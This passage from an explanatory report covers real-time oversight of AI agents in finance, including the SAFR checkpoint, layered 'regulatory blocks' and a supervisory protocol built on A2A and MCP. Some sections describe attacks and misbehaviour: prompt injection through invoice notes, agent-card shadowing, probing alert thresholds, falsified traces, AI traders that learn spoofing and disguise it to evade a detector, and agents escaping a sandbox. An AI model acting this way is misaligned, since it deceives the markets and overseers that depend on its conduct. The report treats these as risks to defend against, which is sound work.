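This is convincing for much of what the FCA does today, where slow detection is the bigger problem, but less convincing as a forecast. Mis-selling has been slow partly because people did the selling. A sales team might need months to put 10,000 customers into an unsuitable loan, while an AI agent could do it in a day. Mills considers what might happen, mainly to prices and products, if many consumers let agents move their savings continuously. If those agents all moved savings out of the same bank at once, it would face a run. A few fast failures could also cost more than many slow ones.

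For firms, Mills expects more automation where an action is routine and easy to reverse, and stronger controls where it is high-value or matters to a customer's outcome. The FCA could apply the same principle to itself and let its AI place a short hold on a suspicious payment, but doing so without asking would put the AI at the observer level, which Mills rules out. Under his model, something inside the firm has to stop a fast-moving agent before a supervisor has seen the alert.

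## The case for checks inside the firm, with records for the regulator

In the third approach to real-time oversight, software inside the firm runs runtime checks, which test an agent's proposed actions before they take effect. The regulator sets requirements for these checks and reads the records. GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation* is a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. It credits the Board's report on AI with two points that favour this approach: people cannot monitor agents' decisions in real time at scale, and an agent's mistakes may be impossible to undo.

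The main example is SAFR, which the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published on 3 July 2026. Boksic's *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (2026), an article by a company that sells monitoring software, says MAS wrote SAFR with eight industry members, including HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa. SAFR covers agents that act on their own, for instance by making payments, placing orders or approving credit, rather than agents that only advise a person.

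SAFR is an industry framework that MAS does not run as a service. Baker McKenzie notes that SAFR is not regulatory guidance and does not anticipate any. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* still advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, because MAS's earlier AI frameworks also began as voluntary work with industry and now shape its conversations with firms. MAS has separately consulted on AI risk guidelines that set out supervisory expectations, as Ang and Samynathan (2026) explain in *Fintech 2026*. SAFR gives MAS no new right to read a firm's records, so a regulator that wanted to rely on those records would have to make them compulsory.

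### How SAFR works

Boksic lists three gaps that the SAFR paper identifies in firms' existing controls. Firms test a model before they deploy it and audit it later, but nothing checks an action at the moment the agent proposes it. When software refers a problem to staff, it typically sends an email or flags it on a dashboard, with no deadline and no record of the response, much like Knight's 97 emails. And each firm has built its own safeguards, which don't work with other firms' safeguards.

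SAFR's remedy is its checkpoint, where each proposed action arrives with a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI* describes four components that use this envelope:

- **Agent identity** ties the action to an agent in the firm's registry. This happens before any other check.
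- **The controls repository** is the firm's rulebook. It holds rules from the firm's own policies, regulation, product terms and the customer's instructions.
- **The disposition engine** compares the action with the relevant rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe.
- **The audit log** records every decision in a form that lets a reader detect later changes. The firm can add entries but not edit old ones.

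Some rules have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a payment is within a limit. Others need a judgement about probabilities, such as whether the agent's evidence is good enough. The engine chooses an outcome by weighing how reversible the action is, how much money it involves, how badly it could hurt a customer, how sensitive it is for regulation, and how unusual it is.

Firms can install the checkpoint in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. With native integration, the agent produces the record before each action. The other option is a gateway, separate software that intercepts an existing agent's outgoing requests.

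### One payment through the checkpoint

Suppose the bank whose agent pays small businesses' invoices adopts SAFR. The details here are invented.

1. **Proposal.** The agent proposes to pay a paper supplier £14,200. Its envelope gives the amount, the account, the reason (an invoice due on Friday) and a trace of the tools and data it used. The trace includes an email from Tuesday with new account details for the supplier.
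2. **Identity.** The checkpoint finds the agent in the bank's registry and continues. It would have stopped an unregistered program here.
3. **Rules.** The checkpoint retrieves three rules. The customer lets the agent pay up to £20,000 at a time. The bank requires a matching purchase order. The regulator requires someone at the bank to look at any payment above £10,000 to a new payee, and the bank treats a changed account as a new payee.
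4. **Outcome.** The payment meets the first two rules but needs a person under the third, so the engine escalates it. An employee phones the supplier, learns that its account has not changed, and rejects the payment.
5. **Record.** The log keeps the envelope as the agent submitted it, the customer's mandate, the rules, the outcome and the basis for it. It also shows how long each stage took: a fraction of a second for the software and 25 minutes for the employee.

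Other payments by the same agent could have the other outcomes:

| Proposed payment | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| £640 to a regular cleaner | Auto-execute | Routine and within every limit |
| £4,900 to a new supplier | Observe | Within the limits but unusual, so it goes through with a flag for monitoring |
| £14,200 to a changed account | Escalate | A person must look at it first |
| £26,000 to a regular supplier | Deny | Above the customer's £20,000 limit |

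The checkpoint detects the £14,200 fraud before any money leaves, so the 25 minutes the employee takes only delay the customer's payment. But this works only if a rule catches the problem. An agent that pays one invoice eleven times might pass every test above, since each payment matches a real purchase order and stays within the limit. The repository also needs a rule that checks each payment against those the agent has already made.

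The check could also look for warning signs in the agent. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes a Barclays research system that "reads the mind" of agents based on language models and flags when they are about to do something risky.

Firms have tested SAFR in payments and treasury work, wealth management and compliance reviews, and client services, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). Fintech News Singapore lists examples from Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC with Bank of Singapore. MAS expects its Future of Finance Institute to support further pilots, and the institute has opened, according to MAS's *Future of Finance Institute Commences Operations, Starting with AI in Finance* (2026).

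### Why put the check beside the agent

A check may have to act very quickly. At Knight Capital, unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. If Knight had connected its $2 million limit to the router, the limit could have stopped the orders after about one second, without anyone calling the regulator.

A check at the regulator would add a network delay to every action. If the regulator is in the same city, the signal takes less than a millisecond. Between London and Singapore, light needs at least a tenth of a second for the round trip through fibre-optic cable. That delay doesn't matter when paying a supplier's invoice, but Knight's router averaged about 150 executions in that time. For most firms, outages would probably matter more than distance. If the regulator's checkpoint went down, every agent that depended on it would have to stop or carry on unchecked, whereas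 a failure at a firm's own checkpoint would affect only that firm.

Keeping the check inside the firm also keeps confidential data there. The envelope for one payment contains the invoice, the supplier's bank details and the agent's reasons, and a trading agent's envelope could reveal what a fund plans to buy. If the regulator had to approve each action, it would receive all of this from every firm, and its database would be an obvious target for thieves. With a local check, the regulator can ask for totals and look at individual envelopes only when something seems wrong.

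Supporters also argue that local checks make it clear who is responsible. If the regulator's AI had approved the £14,200 payment, the bank could reasonably say that the regulator shared the blame. When the bank runs the check, it has to explain why it lacked a suitable rule. Majewski (2026), in *Taming the Agent*, reads SAFR as reinforcing the principle that firms are fully responsible for their AI and cannot pass that responsibility to the vendor. Firms can gain too. In a 2025 speech, *Creating the future of finance*, the head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, said that robust safeguards are a key factor in how much autonomy AI gets at work.

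### Weak rules and missing agents

One objection is that a firm can write weak checks for itself. Suppose the bank's agent makes 2,000 payments a day, and the bank escalates any payment more than twice the supplier's usual amount. If this rule flags 3% of payments and each takes five minutes to review, staff spend five hours a day on reviews. Raising the threshold to five times the usual amount might cut that to one hour. The log would still be complete and accurate, but it would show fewer problems. A regulator that read only the outcomes would think the agent had improved. The regulator also has to read the rules and know when the bank changed them.

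The firm also chooses which actions go through the checkpoint, and an action that bypasses it leaves no entry. This can happen by accident. Knight's technician updated seven servers and missed the eighth, and a bank that installs a check beside each of 50 agents could similarly miss one. A gateway is safer here if every payment has to pass through it.

A gateway also receives the agent's actual request, whereas native integration depends on the agent's own account. According to Boksic, the SAFR paper itself warns that a sophisticated attack could make an agent submit a false but consistent trace. An unaltered log can still be false, because it contains only what the software wrote in it.

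A firm could strengthen the check by having someone outside it confirm part of the action. Erik P, who responded to the same Financial Stability Board consultation as an individual, gives cash machines as an example. When a customer withdraws money from another bank's machine, separate authorities each verify part of the transaction, such as the customer's identity or the state of the account. For the invoice, the supplier's bank could confirm whether the new account belongs to the supplier.

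Another gap is that a registry works only for agents the bank knows about, which may not include those that customers bring themselves. If a customer gives her own agent her password, the bank sees what looks like the customer logging in and has no reason to apply its rules for agents. In November 2026, Chia warned consumers not to share their login details with AI agents because safeguards were still too weak (Goh (2026), in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol through which customers' agents and financial institutions could exchange trusted information. The same week as Chia's warning, MAS's chairman named safe agentic transactions as one of three national AI missions for finance (Gan (2026), in *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*).

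The other main problem is that no firm sees the whole market, and better rules inside the firm would not solve it. In the earlier example of ten banks, all seven planned bond sales could have passed the sellers' own checks. An IMF note on AI agents in payments lists correlated behaviour among the risks, and its remedies include mandates and audit trails. Those remedies work on one agent or one firm at a time, so they would do little about decisions that are each sound but harmful in combination.

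### Four layers of regulatory blocks

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes a design that keeps the fast checks inside the firm and adds outside layers to deal with both objections. The design consists of "regulatory blocks", software modules that range from fixed rules to AI agents.

| Layer | Who runs it | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| Module beside each model | The firm | Checks inputs and outputs, and slows or isolates the model within milliseconds |
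| Firm-level layer | The firm | Combines data from all the modules and can cut off models across the firm |
| Regulator's agents | The regulator | Look for dangerous patterns across firms |
| Audit blocks | Independent auditors | Give assurance from outside the firm |

Besides approving or rejecting actions, the module watches for a fall in the model's performance, unfair treatment of customers, and attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. Ten trading agents may each stay within their own limits but together exceed the firm's, so the firm-level layer adds information that a single module lacks, such as the firm's total position and available cash.

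Many firms send anonymised, aggregated figures and event logs up through the layers to the regulator, which combines them with public market data and searches for collusion, concentrated risks or coordinated cyberattacks. The regulator can also send rules down to firms by publishing a compulsory update, such as a new limit, in a form that software can read. The firm's systems turn the update into checks for each module, and the log records which version of the policy was in force for each decision.

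Kurshan and colleagues suggest secure multiparty computation as one way to protect firms' data. In a simple version, three banks want to tell the regulator how many payments they blocked in total without revealing their own figures of 12, 30 and 18. Each pair of banks agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts. The banks might then report 322, −120 and −142. The regulator can't work out any bank's true figure from these reports, but they add up to 60, the correct total.

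### The spoofing case study

Kurshan and colleagues illustrate the design with spoofing, a form of market manipulation. A trader who wants to sell shares first places large orders to buy them, without intending to buy. Other traders take the orders as a sign of demand, and the price rises. The trader sells at the higher price and cancels the buy orders.

AI traders have learned to spoof in simulations. In one study that Kurshan and colleagues describe, a generative model that placed orders learned to spoof and to disguise it as market making, the legitimate business of offering to buy and sell throughout the day. In another, a program that learned by trial and error, with profit as its only goal, could discover spoofing by itself as long as it could place and cancel orders.

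Researchers then tried to correct both traders. They trained the generative model against a spoofing detector, and the model eventually avoided detection by becoming an honest market maker. Byrd gave the trial-and-error trader feedback that discouraged order sequences resembling known spoofing strategies, which significantly reduced its spoofing.

The case study assigns these tools to layers, with the two correction methods beside the models. A firm-level detector would combine orders from all the firm's agents, because one agent could place the false orders while another made the sale, and neither agent's activity would look like spoofing on its own. If the two agents belonged to different firms, the regulator's layer would have to connect their activity. That layer would also monitor volatility and how well prices reflected information, log suspicious patterns and alert a human investigator.

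In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan and colleagues only describe how layered controls would fit together, although the abstract presents the case study as showing how they quarantine harmful behaviour in real time. Other studies simulated the traders and the corrections separately, but nobody ran the four layers as one system or measured them in a real market. The corrections also changed how the traders learned, which is useful evidence about training but does not test whether a module can recognise spoofing by a live agent and isolate it in time.

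### How much the outer layers add

The layers address the problem of weak rules fairly well. The regulator can impose a minimum standard through compulsory updates, and because the log records the policy version, an auditor can see when the bank raised its threshold from two to five times the usual amount. Kurshan and colleagues also want independently designed blocks from different vendors, so that a flaw or an attack is less likely to defeat all of them. But the firm still hosts the first two layers, which supply most of the regulator's data. The regulator can check trading data against public market feeds, but for invoices it would need something like the payment operator's records. The auditors' independence would depend partly on who pays them, which the paper does not specify.

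The answer to the market-wide problem is less complete, partly because anonymised totals hide details the regulator needs. The 40 insurers in the earlier example would have to report separate totals for each AI model they used to expose a faulty one. Spoofing across two firms is even harder to detect, because the regulator has to match individual orders within fractions of a second. The exchanges' order records would be a better source for that.

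Timing is also a problem, because the firms' data shows what their agents have done or proposed. The regulator would learn about the ten banks' sales only once they had started. Danielsson and Uthemann's direct links are meant to reveal such plans beforehand. A regulator could use those links to ask about hypothetical shocks in calm periods and leave the immediate checks to the firms.

Compulsory updates would let the regulator respond quickly without approving each action, but they weaken the argument about responsibility. If an update wrongly blocked salary payments at every bank, the banks could fairly blame the regulator. The regulator could test each update at a few banks first, but during a fast-moving attack the other banks would have to wait for protection.

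## What a supervisory protocol must specify

Under any of the three approaches, a regulator's software would have to exchange messages with firms' software. A protocol is the set of rules for who may send these messages, what they may contain and what the recipient must do next.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues for shared protocols and technical systems outside the agents. These would link actions to the people behind them, shape how agents interact, and help detect and remedy harm. The approach suits a regulator, which cannot retrain every firm's agent but can set conditions for connecting to its channel.

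### The protocols agents already use

A regulator could build on existing protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, such as a bank's customer database, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects one agent to another. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects. A2A's first stable version came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

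In A2A, an agent publishes a card that describes what it can do, how to reach it and how to log in. Another agent can then send it messages, follow the progress of a numbered task and collect the result. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the sender never sees the other agent's model, memory or plan. This helps companies that want to do business without revealing how their systems work, but a supervisor often needs the information that A2A hides. If the invoice agent considered a payment and decided against it, the authority would have to demand the record of that decision separately.

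MCP comes closer, because a bank could use it to let the authority's AI read the agent's log. But Mills warns that a bank could build an MCP connection that technically complies while exposing as little as possible. He also finds that MCP lacks strong identity guarantees, clear mandates and strong audit standards, because its designers intended it for general use.

The version of the Model Context Protocol released on 28 July 2026 helps a little. Each request now includes the operation's name in a header, so a gateway can decide whether to allow the request without reading the rest of it, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post. However, clients "should" identify themselves but don't have to, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog.

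### Who is speaking

Before acting on a message, the recipient has to know who sent it and who is responsible for it. Mills notes that the UK does not define agent identity and has no registry of agent operators, so a firm can't tell a genuine agent from an impersonator. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that one account may host several agents with different permissions, so an account name isn't enough to identify the sender. The identity also has to be traceable to the firm, which remains legally responsible.

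IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and communications regulator, recommends giving each agent a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically, and linking that identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A department would be too vague for financial supervision. There, the identity should give the firm's number on the regulator's own register, the agent's number within the firm, the agent's software version and the officer responsible for it. Chan and colleagues use the term "identity binding" for the link between an agent and a legal person.

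Financial regulators have an advantage over open marketplaces in verifying agents. Gong cites research on a blockchain-based registry in which many entries were placeholders rather than working agents. A regulator already licenses its firms, so it could issue each one a digital certificate, which the firm would use to vouch for its agents.

The authority has to identify itself too. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. A bank that accepted such a copy of the regulator's card would send confidential records to the attacker. A2A cards can carry a digital signature, but this proves only that nobody has altered the card. The bank still has to know which signing key belongs to the regulator, and it should get that key directly from the regulator.

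### What each side may ask or order

The law decides what an authority can demand. The protocol has to turn those powers into a list that software can check. For the bank's invoice agent, it might look like this:

| Message | Who may send it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Either side's AI | Must name the agent and the evidence |
| Query | The authority's AI | Covers one agent, a stated period and listed records |
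| Request for clarification or more time | The bank's AI | Once for each query |
| Temporary limit | The authority's AI, after an official approves | Can only reduce what the agent may do, and expires |
| Release | The authority's AI, after an official approves | Must cite the limit it ends |

The official's approval is an assumption here, since who may order a stop needs its own argument. In any case, a person should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have, which is one of IMDA's rules of thumb. For example, if an official needs a court order to freeze an account, the official's AI should need one too.

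Software can apply such a list only if each message names the operation it requests. A2A messages have no field for this, so the receiving agent has to infer the operation from the content, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents. AGNTCY suggests adding the field through A2A's extension mechanism. The declared operation could narrow the sender's existing permissions but never widen them, because otherwise a sender could gain a permission by claiming it.

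A2A also lets an agent pause a task and ask for authorisation. The specification does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. AGNTCY calls for permissions that name an action and a resource, belong to one task and expire quickly. In support, it cites an OpenAI security test in which agents with a legitimate goal escaped their sandbox and reached another company's live systems. An authority's AI would be connected to hundreds of firms, so giving it a broad, permanent permission would be especially dangerous.

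The protocol must also limit firms' questions. If the bank's AI could ask whether a payment of a given size would trigger an alert, ten yes-or-no answers would locate a threshold anywhere between £0 and £1 million to within £1,000. Error messages can also reveal too much. Ghumare advises A2A developers to give the same reply when a task doesn't exist and when the caller isn't allowed to see it. Otherwise, a bank could guess case numbers to find out whether its rivals were under investigation.

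### Shared meanings and a record format

Banks may define "new payee" differently, just as the lenders count complaints differently. The bank in the SAFR example includes any supplier whose account has changed, so it reviewed the fraudulent £14,200 payment. Another bank might include only suppliers it had never paid before. Both could truthfully confirm that they review every payment above £10,000 to a new payee, but the second would send the fraudulent payment without reviewing it.

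A2A doesn't help much with this because it describes an agent's skills through names, tags and examples without defining what they mean, as Ghumare notes. The regulator would have to publish a dictionary, as earlier reporting pilots also set out to do, and then test whether firms apply it consistently. It could send every bank the same 100 invented payments and ask which are to new payees. If two banks disagreed on six of them, those six would show where the definition is unclear.

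Each message would also have to state which edition of the dictionary it uses, because firms won't all update on the same day. When A2A moved to version 1.0, changes to the message format broke older software, and the JavaScript toolkit for the new version reached general release four months after the specification, according to Ghumare.

Regulators have not yet agreed on what an agent's record should contain. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of trading agents based on language models, compares the research with supervisory texts from the US, UK, EU and Canada, among others. None of the texts prescribes a record format for agents or explains how an examiner should test an agent's account of its decisions.

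Some of these texts require records. The EU's AI Act makes operators keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, and US brokers must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail that can recreate the original if a record is changed. Neither rule settles whether an agent's prompts, memory changes and reasoning count as records. The voluntary SAFR framework, which is not on the survey's list, comes closer to specifying a format with its governance envelope.

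Ren and colleagues sketch a possible format using an invented trade. A false headline about the chipmaker Nvidia reaches an agent, which stores the belief that the company's outlook is good and later orders 1,000 shares. The record of that order holds:

- the headline, with its source and time of arrival
- the stored belief and its link to the headline
- the model version and settings
- the agent's reasons and stated confidence
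- the proposed trade, the check against its mandate and the human approval
- the broker's confirmation that 800 shares changed hands
- the result of running the decision again on the same inputs

Each field has a label showing what kind of evidence supports it, and only the agent's reasons are based solely on what the agent reports. If supervisory messages had similar labels, the authority's AI could automatically separate observations from the agent's own reports.

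No one has tried the complete format. None of the surveyed studies recorded everything needed to reconstruct a decision. Gong likewise found no common standard for evidence about agents' payments, and proposes an "evidence envelope" that would link each payment to the agent's mandate, the policy version, the counterparty and any escalation.

### Proof that a message is authentic and fresh

A digital signature lets the recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone changed it on the way. The sender's software computes the signature from the message and a secret key, and the recipient checks it with a matching public key. Changing even one digit of an amount in the message makes the check fail. A correctly signed message passes even if the amount was false when the sender signed it.

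A signature alone doesn't show that a message is new. Suppose the authority limits the invoice agent in March and then sends a signed release. A criminal who has copied the release could send it again in June, when a different limit is in force. To prevent this, the signature should also cover the recipient, the time, a message number and the number of the limit. The bank's software would then reject the copy because it has seen that message number before and because the release cites the wrong limit.

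Duplicates can also happen by accident. According to Ghumare, A2A requires an agent to try to deliver a notification at least once and allows repeats. The Model Context Protocol changelog explains that if the connection breaks during a response, an MCP client has to resend the request under a new number. The recipient can't recognise the repeat from that number, so a supervisory message needs its own number that stays the same when it is resent.

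Orders should also be safe to repeat. If an instruction to lower a limit by £5,000 reaches the bank's software twice, the software might lower the limit by £10,000. An instruction to set the limit at £5,000 has the same effect however often it arrives.

### Fields, free text and hidden instructions

These checks work best on structured messages, which put each piece of information in its own field. Software can confirm that an amount is a positive number of pounds, that the agent is on the register and that the time isn't in the future, and reject anything else. Fields also leave little room for hidden content. A field with 16 possible reason codes carries only four bits of information, which is too little for a sentence, while a 500-character comment has room for several sentences.

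A form can capture only what its designers foresaw. Suppose it lists five reasons for a repeated payment, and the real one is that a supplier's system wrongly reported each payment as failed. The bank's AI would have to choose "other" or, worse, the nearest wrong code. In free text, it could explain what happened. But free text can be ambiguous. "We paused the agent after the incident" might mean for all customers until further notice, or for one customer for a few hours.

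A sensible protocol would use coded fields for anything that has an effect and allow free text only as explanation. If the share of answers coded "other" rose from 2% to 15%, the regulator would know it needed a new code.

The more serious danger of free text is prompt injection. Language models read instructions and data as one stream of text, so a model that should only examine a document may obey a sentence inside it. A fraudster might write in the notes on an invoice that the regulator has already cleared the payment and that the case should be closed. If the bank attaches the invoice to its answer in good faith, the authority's AI may obey the note. Ghumare warns that the descriptions and examples in A2A cards can also carry hidden instructions.

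Subtle changes to text can also affect trading. In one study that Ren and colleagues review, researchers put look-alike letters and hidden text into headlines on a single day. This cut trading systems' annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average, and by up to 17.7.

Telling the model to ignore such instructions isn't a reliable defence. Another study in the survey tested trading agents with 36 attempts to get unauthorised actions through. An agent without rules accepted all 36, and one with the rules in its prompt still accepted 20. In a third design, the agent could only propose a trade in a fixed format, and ordinary software checked its identity, mandate and approvals before allowing that exact trade. This design allowed none of the 36 attempts and all 8 legitimate requests. The researchers present these as results about the mechanism, so they don't show how the design would perform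 against determined attackers in a live market.

The authority could use a similar separation. One model would read the bank's attachments. It would have no tools and could only fill in a form. Ordinary software would check the form, and another process would decide what to do with it. The fraudster's note might still cause the reading model to choose the wrong reason code, but it couldn't cause the model to close the case, because the form would have no box for that.

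The bank should treat incoming content as data even when it comes from the authority and has legal force. An order to change a limit should go to the bank's checkpoint, which verifies the signature, checks that the order is on the permitted list and changes one number. If the bank pasted the authority's words into its agent's prompt, anyone who could imitate those words could steer the agent.

Fields do not fully protect a language model from manipulation. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which a rival shifted AI agents' prices by changing how it presented market data, without changing the numbers. The protocol should therefore fix the order and layout of fields as well as their contents.

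### Deadlines and named people

The deadline for answering a query should depend on how fast the harm grows. The loss from the faulty invoice agent grows by £1,000 a minute, so the protocol might allow two minutes for an answer. A query about why a lender refers fewer vulnerable customers to trained staff could reasonably allow several days. The deadline for acknowledging a query should be shorter, perhaps five seconds, because the authority uses the acknowledgement to confirm that its message arrived.

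The bank's AI also needs an acceptable way to report that it can't answer a question. It could use codes for records that don't exist, records that lawyers have to review first, and questions that a person has to answer. Without these codes, it would have to miss the deadline or send something that only looks like an answer.

When a question does need a person, A2A lets an agent pause for authorisation. The agent that gave it the task can pause too, and the request passes up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. AGNTCY recommends that this person see both the original goal and the specific action the agent now wants to take, since "pay £4,900 to this account" alone gives them little basis for a decision.

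A2A doesn't specify who that person is. A supervisory protocol should require both sides to keep a rota of named people on duty, and should set a time limit after which an unacknowledged request goes to the next person. Otherwise the request could go unanswered, as Knight's 97 emails did. For example, if the bank's payments officer hasn't acknowledged a request within five minutes, it goes to her deputy, and after another five to the executive responsible for payments.

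### One exchange from alert to release

Suppose the bank's invoice agent, registered as INV-7, starts paying the same £4,900 invoice once a minute. Each message below also carries a signature, a recipient, a message number, a case number and a dictionary edition. The people and figures are invented.

| Time | Message | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 10:42:00 | **Alert** from the authority's AI | Agent: INV-7. Pattern: repeated payment. Evidence: the payment operator's records show eleven payments of £4,900 to one account in ten minutes, all with the same invoice number. |
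| 10:42:02 | **Query** from the authority's AI | Records requested: purchase orders, checkpoint rules and outcomes for the eleven payments, and any payments still queued. Legal power: information request. Answer due: 10:44:02. |
| 10:42:20 | **Answer** from the bank's AI | Purchase orders: one, for £4,900. Outcome: auto-execute each time, under rule set 42. Queued: six more payments. Reason: other. Attached: log entries, and the agent's comment that the supplier's system had reported every payment as failed. |
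| 10:46:00 | **Temporary limit** from the authority's AI | Agent: INV-7. Maximum payment to this account: £0. Other payments: unaffected. Expires: 14:46. Approved by: Tom Reid, duty supervisor. |
| 10:46:01 | **Acknowledgement** from the bank's checkpoint | Limit now in force: £0. Payments held: two. Person notified: Priya Shah, payments officer. |
| 13:35:00 | **Release** from the authority's AI | Ends: the 10:46 limit. Condition met: the bank has installed rule set 43, which checks each payment against earlier ones for the same invoice. Approved by: Tom Reid. |

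The agent's comment explains why it kept paying, but the payment operator's records show that all eleven payments went through. The authority's AI can therefore recommend a limit without deciding whether the comment is honest. It uses the comment only to suggest where the bank should look for the fault.

Tom Reid took about three and a half minutes to approve the limit, and the agent made four more payments in that time, worth £19,600. The limit stopped the last two. It applied to only one account, so the bank's other customers could still pay their suppliers.

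The acknowledgement gives the limit now in force, which is more useful than confirming receipt because a bank's server could receive an order and fail to apply it. The authority can also check with the payment operator that the payments have stopped. Before the release, Priya Shah's team ran the fifteen completed payments through the new rules, which allowed the first and denied the other fourteen.

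### When the link fails

If the authority hears nothing from the bank, the network may be down, the bank's software may have crashed, or the bank may be ignoring it. A heartbeat, a short message sent at regular intervals, is a common way to detect the problem. If a heartbeat is due every ten seconds, the two sides could treat the link as lost after three are missed. The July 2026 version of MCP removed its "ping" message, which could have served as a heartbeat, so a regulator using MCP would have to add its own.

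The protocol then has to say what the agent does. If it fails open, it carries on without the link. If it fails closed, it stops until the link returns. Let q be the chance that the agent is faulty during the outage, r the loss per minute if a faulty agent carries on, and c the cost per minute of stopping a healthy one. Failing closed is cheaper when:

q × r > (1 − q) × c

The length of the outage doesn't affect whether failing closed or failing open is better, as long as both costs grow steadily. For the invoice agent, r is £1,000, and late payments might make c about £5. Failing closed is then better only if q is above roughly 0.5%.

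There is also a middle course, in which the agent continues with tighter limits, such as paying only small amounts to regular suppliers. Suppose this cuts the loss from a faulty agent to £50 a minute and costs a healthy one £0.50 a minute. The expected cost per minute would be:

| Situation | Chance of a fault | Carry on | Tighter limits | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned maintenance | 0.01% | £0.10 | £0.50 | £5.00 |
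| Unexplained outage | 0.1% | £1.00 | £0.55 | £5.00 |
| Outage during an open alert | 20% | £200.00 | £10.40 | £4.00 |

The cheapest response differs in each case, so the failure rule should probably depend on what both sides knew when the link went down, although the figures here are invented. The bank's checkpoint would have to store that rule, since it can't reach the authority during an outage.

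The calculation leaves out another drawback of failing closed. As with a checkpoint run by the regulator, a fault at the authority would stop every connected agent, so an attacker could halt the country's automated payments by disabling one system. Stopping can also be unsafe for a single firm. For example, a trading agent may be stopped after it has bought shares but before it makes a second trade to protect against a fall in their price. For such an agent, failing closed should mean cancelling new orders, keeping or completing the protective trades, and calling a person.

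Failing open gives firms a different temptation, because a bank could deliberately disconnect to avoid a query it dislikes. The authority would need to record outages and check whether they tend to coincide with trouble in the payment operator's data.

Limits already in force should stay in force during an outage. If the link had failed at 10:50 in the example, the £0 limit would have stayed until 14:46. An automatic expiry protects the bank from a restriction that the authority forgets about or can't lift. But if the link were still down at 14:46, the limit would end whether or not anyone had fixed the fault. A better rule would require Priya Shah and Tom Reid to speak by phone before then, and would extend the limit for a short, fixed period if they couldn't reach each other.

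### Who would write the protocol

Mills sets out four options for a framework covering AI agents in UK finance. The FCA could develop a trusted agent protocol that firms must follow, develop standards through Open Finance, its programme for sharing customers' financial data, or work with international standard-setters. It could also work with other UK regulators on a protocol for the whole economy, although this might exceed its powers or capacity. Mills recommends the Open Finance route and thinks it could be combined with the mandatory protocol. He accepts that Open Finance may mature more slowly than firms adopt agents.

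All four options are mainly about agents that act for consumers and firms. Their identity rules would be useful for supervision, but their permission rules would fit less well. Open Finance relies on consent that the customer can withdraw, whereas a supervisor's query relies on law, so the bank can't refuse it on the grounds that a customer objects.

Mills says that his supervisory model needs agent-to-agent protocols designed for regulation. The FCA could write these as an extension to A2A, which would still handle the connection and track tasks. Firms would then not have to build a second communication system, and regulators in other countries could reuse the format with their own legal powers filled in. Waiting for a complete framework also has a drawback. Mills finds that payment companies and suppliers of corporate identity systems are already building their own, incompatible ways to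 verify agents.

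## What regulators' deployments and compliance pilots have shown

As of December 2026, there is no publicly known case of a regulator's AI exchanging messages with firms' agents and constraining them, though one could exist without publicity. But regulators have spent about ten years building parts of such a system. UK regulators ran reporting rules as code on test data from banks, and central banks have tested AI that reads news about borrowers or searches payments for signs of crime. Several authorities now use AI to monitor markets.

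### Rules as code

The FCA and the Bank of England explored Digital Regulatory Reporting (DRR) in hackathons in 2016 and 2017, and in 2018 they ran their first pilot with six large financial firms. Normally each firm interprets the reporting rules itself and builds or buys software to produce the figures. In the pilot, every firm ran the same code, supplied by the regulator.

The FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Pilot Phase 1 Report* describes a prototype for two rules. Under the mortgage rule, no more than 15% of a lender's new mortgages can exceed 4.5 times the borrower's declared income. The capital rule requires a bank's core capital to be at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. A check worked like this:

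1. Engineers and experts on the rule wrote it in JavaScript, an ordinary programming language.
2. The regulator's computer sent the code to the firms' computers over a shared ledger.
3. The code ran on invented data, which the firms supplied in a standard format.
4. The regulator and the firm both saw whether the firm had passed.

The regulator could run a check at any time, whereas the real mortgage return arrives once a quarter. The regulator could also pull data directly from a firm's computer. This was an early supervisory channel, but neither side used AI, and the regulator could not use it to stop a loan.

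The hard part was writing the code, because somebody had to decide questions such as whether annual bonuses count as income before it could run. Suppose a lender counts bonuses and sells 2,000 mortgages in a quarter, of which 290 exceed the income limit. That is 14.5%, so the lender passes. Leaving bonuses out would put another 20 mortgages over the limit, raising the share to 15.5%, and the lender would fail.

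The pilot team ran into this problem even in rules that regulators had meant to be unambiguous. Many instructions lacked the detail that code needs, so people had to add their own assumptions. The instructions were also scattered across many legal documents. The team considered using language-processing software to translate them into code but had too few people to try it. Today's language models would write the code much faster, but it would still rest on a guess about the bonuses unless the regulator settled the question.

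### What the code would save

A second pilot, in 2019, assessed whether DRR was worth paying for. HSBC joined the original six firms. The FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2 Viability Assessment* reports the results, but it gives the project team's views and relies on a small survey, so its figures are estimates.

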